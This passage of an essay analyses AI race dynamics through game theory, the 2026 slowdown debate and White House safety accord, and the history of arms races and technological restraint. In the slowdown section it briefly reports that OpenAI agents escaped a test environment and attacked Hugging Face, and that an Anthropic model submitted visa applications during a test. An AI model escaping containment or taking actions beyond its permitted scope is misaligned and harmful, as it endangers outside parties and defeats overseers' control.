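|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Little, apart from a warning that it might reconsider | Unconditional cooperation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Full safeguards | A rival's release of a dangerous system without them | Tit for tat, with a limit on retaliation |
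| Anthropic, 2026 | Its own plan, short of the industry-wide measures | Confidence that rivals follow the stricter measures | Suspicious tit for tat |

The starting point matters. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate from the first round, but two suspicious players, each waiting for the other to cooperate, can wait for ever. If every company adopted Anthropic's conditional promise and none moved first, all of them could keep their word and the stricter measures would never take effect. A joint agreement with a common starting date would solve this. (The comparison applies only to the stricter measures, since Anthropic's own plan includes many safeguards that do not depend on rivals.)

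OpenAI's clause starts from the better position but can lead to a gradual decline. Suppose five companies have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and one of them drops to 3. The other four could each fall to just above 3 and still be more protective than that company. Each might also find that its own change adds little to the overall risk, although the four changes together add a lot. None of OpenAI's four conditions requires it to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

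Tit for tat works by hurting the defector. An AI company that retaliates against a careless rival by weakening its own safeguards may win back some customers, but it also raises the danger to itself and to people outside the race. Withholding a benefit from the rival, such as access to computing power, would be a better threat.

### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

Pressure for a joint slowdown came first from inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Several prominent scientists, including Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Dawn Song, added supporting comments.

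That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026) cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on Saturday 12 September (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). His other reason for a slowdown was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

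Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that the second required coordination across the industry and, in some forms, government help to overcome legal obstacles.

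Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed that the pace should slow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. AI stocks fell when the markets reopened. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that by 14 September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

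On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law normally protects customers from companies that agree to restrict output, but here it could penalise an agreement that might resolve the dilemma. In Ostrom's terms, it is unclear whether outside authorities accept the right of the users, here the AI companies, to organise.

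US House Speaker Johnson ruled out a moratorium for fear of losing to China, while Chinese commentators doubted that any American company would really slow down. On 10 October, University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, still described a deadlock in which Washington feared that slowing down would let China catch up and Beijing feared that it would fall further behind. Zhang and Du recommended narrower cooperation that would not require either side to slow down, such as containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software.

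On 29 September Trump signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use;
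- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before because the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

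On 4 October, Trump followed the accord with a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission enforces antitrust law, so its involvement may make the companies more willing to meet, though it does not stop private lawsuits. The task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the task force had told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

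The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each is also to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold its board committee's first meeting by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

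By Ostrom's standards, the signatories now have a forum for making rules and the beginnings of a monitoring system. But each company hires its own auditor, Chinese developers are outside the agreement, and there is no set penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. State laws provide for small fines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation by a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Paypers reported in November. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the developer's revenue. The law mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so it does not limit the speed of AI development either.

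### A shortage of assurance, or cheap talk

Connor Martin, the expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations, says the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But if that assurance is all they need, their game is a stag hunt.

This matters for judging the accord, because an agreement that provides information without penalties can hold in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The accord would also have to show how fast each company is developing its next model, and its auditors learn little about that by checking whether the company's controls work. The evaluators in Amodei's proposal would learn more, because they would have access to training as well as finished models.

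In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman applies the same reasoning to governments, but argues that each can be confident of the other's restraint without trusting it. Wagman proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which kinds of development they will slow or stop when those signs appear. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that both sides prefer to comply.

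Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. The task force cannot fine countries, but it publishes lists of those with weak controls, and banks then treat business with them as riskier. Banks do this to protect themselves, so they penalize the listed countries without having to sacrifice anything for the common good. Insurers or large customers might penalize AI developers in the same way if a trusted body published comparable lists.

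A more sceptical reading is that the calls for restraint were cheap talk, the game theorists' term for messages that bind nobody and require no sacrifice to send. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products, and Basu cites reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $2 trillion. This behaviour fits a race in which companies praise caution without slowing down. It does not prove insincerity, because a company in a stag hunt would also keep racing if it doubted its rivals.

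The statements are weak evidence, because both sincere and insincere companies have reason to make them. In the earlier doom model, losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. An optimist who puts the risk at 5 per cent will build whatever its rival does, but its expected payoff rises from −0.45 to 0.5 if the rival pauses. A cautious developer who puts the risk at 20 per cent would pause if its rival did, which would raise its expected payoff from −1.8 to 0. Both benefit from persuading the rival to pause, so both will call for a slowdown. The economist Robert Aumann made a similar point in 1990 about promises to cooperate in a stag hunt.

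A promise that requires a sacrifice can distinguish a cautious developer from an optimist. The optimist gains 0.95 from its rival's pause and the cautious developer gains 1.8, so only the cautious one would give up, say, 1.4 to persuade its rival. Letting outside evaluators watch the whole development process could be such a promise, especially since a company that planned to break an agreement would have more to lose from being watched. Anthropic's commitment to do this is therefore better evidence than its essay, provided the evaluators get the access and can report what they find.

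OpenAI's decision to delay its public share offering until it could make "confident safety decisions" also looks costly, but less so if the company can raise the money privately. The accord's December and January deadlines are a weaker test of a company's intentions, because one that intended to race could hire an auditor, form a committee and meet them all without slowing down.

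## How past arms races escalated, stalled and ended

Rival governments doubted each other's promises long before AI. During the First World War the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker serving in an ambulance unit, began to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the pair that became famous. If x and y are the armament levels of two countries, then

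- dx/dt = ky − ax + g
- dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left sides are the rates at which the two countries add arms. On the right, k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms slows it down. The constants g and h represent standing grievances, which lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival.

The countries are in balance when neither level is changing. The first equation then gives x = (ky + g)/a, so one more unit of arms in the second country raises the first country's preferred level by k/a. Likewise, one more unit in the first raises the second's preferred level by l/b. Suppose the first country adds one unit. The second responds with l/b units, and the first answers those with kl/(ab) units. If that figure is below 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off. If it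 is above 1, each round is larger. With positive grievances, the countries therefore settle at a stable balance only if

ab > kl

For the arms race to be stable, the product of the cost terms must exceed the product of the reaction terms. In both cases below, the countries start with no arms and have grievances of 10. The cost terms are 2 and the reaction terms are 1 in the stable case, and these values are swapped in the runaway case.

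| Years | Arms of each country, stable case | Arms of each country, runaway case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

An unstable race can also end in disarmament. Suppose that goodwill replaces the grievances in the runaway case, so that g and h are −10. Each country's arms then change at the rate x − 10. If both start at 11, they reach 20 in 2.3 years and keep climbing, but if both start at 9, they disarm completely in the same time. The result depends on whether the rivals start above or below 10, a tipping point like the one in a stag hunt.

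More rivals make stability harder to reach. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable. For example, with reaction terms of 1 and cost terms of 1.5, two countries are stable but three are not, because each reacts to two rivals instead of one.

Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They fit his main example, the growth of military spending by the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. But spending can also grow exponentially because of pressure from a country's own arms industry, or because both countries fear a third. Smith reports that most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of this kind in military data. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around when both tested nuclear weapons. Nikolaidou and Smith also call the model's results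 on real data disappointing. The model is more useful for showing what can stop a build-up than for predicting one.

Arms races in nature are also limited by the resources they use. In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described how an improvement in a predator can favour a counter-improvement in its prey, which can then favour a further improvement in the predator. Selection can act more strongly on the side with more to lose. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so selection for speed is stronger in rabbits.

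Some newts in western North America carry enough poison to kill several people, and garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance. The most resistant snakes tend to crawl more slowly. Charles Hanifin and two colleagues reported in 2008 that in up to a third of the places they compared, the snakes were so resistant that the local newts could no longer harm them. In other places, both species had escalated together or had barely escalated. Similar pressures led to different results, as in the bacterial replay experiments.

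### How often arms races end in war

Political scientists have argued since the late 1970s about whether arms races lead to war. Miller (2025) presents three of the best-known counts together and adds a new one. Each count compares disputes that followed an arms race with disputes that did not.

| Count | Disputes that followed an arms race | War after an arms race | War without one |
|---|---|---|---|
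| Michael Wallace, 1979 | 28 of 99 | 82% | 4% |
| Paul Diehl, 1983 | 13 of 86 | 23% | 12% |
| Susan Sample, 1997 | 53 of 257 | 26% | 8% |
| Miller, 2025 | 95 of 2,324 | 21% | 8% |

Wallace's figure is almost certainly too high. He never published his measure of an arms race, and Diehl could not reproduce it. The measure may have counted build-ups by only one side as arms races. Much of his support came from the two world wars, which he split into many pairs of countries, counting each pair separately. Chance could easily explain the difference in Diehl's own count, but not the differences in Sample's and Miller's.

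Even the frequency of arms races depends on the definition. They preceded 28 per cent of Wallace's disputes but only 4 per cent of Miller's, which cover confrontations between strategic rivals. According to the codebook for Miller's data, *mmb_war*, he removed a race between Ethiopia and Somalia in the 1970s because the figures showed only one year of Somali mobilisation. The two countries went to war in 1977, so removing the race weakens the measured link between races and war. Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, makes the more basic objection that two countries may both be arming without arming against each other, and that their motives are hard to observe.

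All these counts start from disputes, so they miss any race that deterred one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by first identifying races among strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993 and then checking what followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign of deterrence. Hostility might still cause both the arming and the fighting. They tried to control for this statistically, but nobody can measure everything that makes two governments hostile.

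On the more careful counts, about three quarters of disputes that follow an arms race stop short of war, so arms races do not inevitably lead to war. Most wars also start without one. Only a tenth of the wars in Miller's data followed a mutual build-up, and Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. But the risk of war accumulates over repeated confrontations. If each has an independent 21 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance that at least one of five does is 69 per cent.

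### When one side's safety threatens the other

States that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony.

This dilemma is milder when a state can survive being cheated, because it can wait to see what its rival does. A state that one surprise attack could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign. Jervis adds that cooperation is safest when cheating does little immediate harm but a breakdown of cooperation would hurt everyone in the long run.

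The available weapons matter too. Jervis combines two questions about them into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons for attack and defence look alike** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states have reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often all be secure |
| **They look different** | Aggression is possible, but preparations for it give warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming others |

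Beliefs about weapons can matter as much as the weapons themselves. Jervis argues that European leaders before 1914 acted as if they lived in the most dangerous kind of world because they thought that attack had the advantage. The technology actually favoured defence, and had they understood this, they could have lived in the safest kind. Governments can also overlook an option. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

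Nuclear missiles on submarines show how technology can remove the reason to race. Neither side's submarine missiles can destroy the other's, so neither side has to match the other's numbers as long as it can still retaliate. Much AI belongs in the upper row of the table because a system that finds software flaws for repair can also find them for attack.

Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that a greater advantage for attackers is not always worse. Wars are likely when attack is very easy, but they tend to be short. When attackers have a moderate advantage, states pay for large forces to deter each other and fight longer, more destructive wars if deterrence fails. The security dilemma also explains only some rivalries, because reassurance about weapons will not end a contest between states that want incompatible things. Jervis later argued that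 the dilemma had not caused the Cold War, as Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In 1940 the two countries' research was about level, according to the US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. Then, in January 1941, the German physicist Walter Bothe made an error that led Germany to rule out graphite for its reactors. The physicist Leo Szilard had recently persuaded American researchers to stop publishing, so the Germans could not discover the mistake from American papers. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

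The Allies did not know this. In November 1944, a team following their armies across Europe found strong evidence that the German programme had never got beyond research. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes the team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, as concluding that Germany "had no atom bomb". The last fears of a German bomb ended in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium. The United States tested an atomic bomb three months later and used two more against Japan in August.

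Better intelligence might have slowed the Manhattan Project, as the Bulletin suggests, but it is very hard to prove that a secret programme does not exist. Starting the project was a reasonable response to what people knew in 1942. That does not explain why it continued after November 1944, since Germany, the original rival, had dropped out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left then, but almost everyone else stayed. The war with Japan was still going on, the factories were nearly ready, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Miller and Arbatov's *Mad Momentum Redux?* recounts that in 1967 Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, spoke of a "mad momentum" behind new nuclear weapons. He meant that once a weapon works, many people press the government to buy it.

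In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews later work on the plan's failure, including an argument that no rival will regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A fairer plan might have failed too, because Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945 and was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors.

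The decision to build the hydrogen bomb was less constrained. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against a crash programme. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought instruments outside the Soviet Union would probably detect a test, so a violation would not stay secret for long. According to Jervis, opponents of the programme believed the United States could safely fall behind, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

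President Truman sided with the supporters of the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. The opponents had a good case, because the United States already had a growing stock of atomic bombs and could have resumed work after a Soviet test. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. A pause might therefore have done the United States little harm but still failed to stop the Soviet Union.

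### A naval treaty and two nuclear programmes

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy stopped a race to build battleships. They scrapped dozens of ships, some still under construction, and agreed not to build new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions. Japan could keep 3 tons of battleships for every 5 tons that the United States and Britain could each keep.

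Richardson's cost terms help explain why the powers agreed. Japan's navy was taking about a third of the national budget, Britain was deep in debt, and the US Congress did not want to pay for more ships. Compliance was easy to observe because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. The treaty also made Japan easier to defend by barring the United States and Britain from strengthening many of their Pacific bases. American codebreakers helped settle the ratio. Japan's delegates were holding out for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but the codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions and knew the delegates would accept 60.

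The powers then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty, in 1930, limited cruisers too, but it angered Japanese naval officers who already resented the ratio. An ultranationalist shot Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister who had accepted the second treaty, and Japan invaded Manchuria the next year. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, whose limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

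The interwar naval limits held back battleship building for more than a decade. Aschenbrenner cites them as agreements that made matters worse, and they did redirect some of the competition and leave Japanese officers with a grievance. They failed after Japan's aims had changed. Different politics in Tokyo might have preserved them, although no limit on ships could have satisfied a government that had decided to expand by force.

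The nuclear rivalry between Argentina and Brazil ended more completely. In the 1970s, military governments ran both countries and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both later worked in secret on enriching uranium, which can fuel reactors or bombs. In 1979 they settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and a year later they agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Their presidents then visited each other's sensitive nuclear plants, and in 1991 the countries created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites.

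The two governments first reduced the grievance, then grew used to seeing each other's work, and only then accepted formal inspection. They could go slowly because neither was about to get a bomb and neither expected the other to attack. Neither government is known to have decided to build a bomb, so the race may have been less serious than foreign observers feared. This sequence is a good model for rivals who start early, but not for those who believe a decisive weapon is a year away.

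Of these outcomes, the failure to control the atomic bomb in 1946 looks the hardest to have avoided, since control would have required a different Soviet government or a much more trusting American one. The hydrogen bomb decision depended on a narrower judgement about how much risk to its security the United States could accept. The naval treaty and the South American agreements depended on leaders who acted at a favourable moment that others could easily have missed.

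### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for any other country to do so. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned their development, production and stockpiling but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme to tens of thousands of employees, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

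A government can therefore sign a popular treaty and break it on a vast scale for well over a decade. Biological research is easy to hide in ordinary-looking laboratories, and the same may be true of AI research that needs little computing power. American restraint did not reassure the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled believing that the United States had a secret programme until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found none.

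Yet the United States did not lose by keeping the agreement. It suspected cheating but did not rebuild its biological arsenal, because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons and its generals had never found biological weapons very useful. Being cheated (S in the payoff matrix) was therefore tolerable. The violation would have been far more dangerous if the weapon had given its owner control over everyone else.

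### Which technologies societies can refuse

The strongest historical case for determinism rests on selection between whole societies, similar to selection between firms, rather than on single decisions. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe called this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Societies may adopt or reject a technology for many reasons, but if it brings wealth or military strength, those that adopt it tend to conquer, outgrow or intimidate those that don't copy it in time. Over time, most of the surviving societies use it, even if few people in any of them wanted it.

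In a standard example, Japan's rulers restricted firearms in the seventeenth century and let gun-making decline for some two hundred years, while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. The policy lasted only while no stronger rival could threaten Japan. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Historians disagree about how far the rulers meant to give up guns, since many remained in villages.

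Dafoe's argument allows for some choice. It applies best to the whole world over long periods, and a single country may have wide freedom for decades. That freedom depends partly on how large an advantage a technology gives. If the technology makes its users' power grow 1 percentage point a year faster, an equal that refuses it has half their power after about 70 years. At 10 points a year, this takes about seven years. A technology that offered a decisive lead within months would leave the least room for refusal. The strength of competition also changes with the distribution of power among states.

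Many countries have turned down powerful technologies. About thirty have explored or sought nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. In *No True Scotland*, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas (writing as criticalmaas) collects premodern cases in which societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and concludes that more paths are workable than people usually assume.

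A determinist can answer that most of these countries refused something that others kept. This is a serious objection if a single builder can endanger everyone, as in the doom model. Nuclear restraint limited how many countries had the bomb, but it did not stop the bomb from being built. Cases of universal restraint are rarer and mostly involve technologies that promised no decisive gain, such as human reproductive cloning. They show that universal restraint is possible, but not that it would hold for a technology with gains as large as many people expect from AI.

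### What the lists leave out

Lists of past arms races can overstate or understate how regularly rivals escalate. They overstate it when they omit races that ended early, which seldom get a name. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals begin to arm, 80 soon lose interest, and 5 of the remaining 20 go to war. A historian who studies only the 20 famous races will find that a quarter end in war, although the rate for all build-ups is 5 per cent.

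Lists of technologies that people chose not to pursue can mislead if they include ones dropped because they were too expensive or did not work. Airlines gave up supersonic passenger flights mainly because they lost money, so the case is little evidence that people can resist a technology that would benefit them. But if determinists dismiss every abandoned technology as useless, their theory becomes impossible to refute. Maas therefore favours including cases permissively. This works only if the list also records how useful each technology would have been to the people who refused it, and whether a rival was ready to use it against them.

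No list of past arms races includes the worst possible outcomes. If the Cold War had ended in a large nuclear war, there might be few historians left to record it. The absence of such a war is therefore weaker evidence that nuclear rivalry was safe than the absence of a disaster would be for a danger that leaves its witnesses alive.
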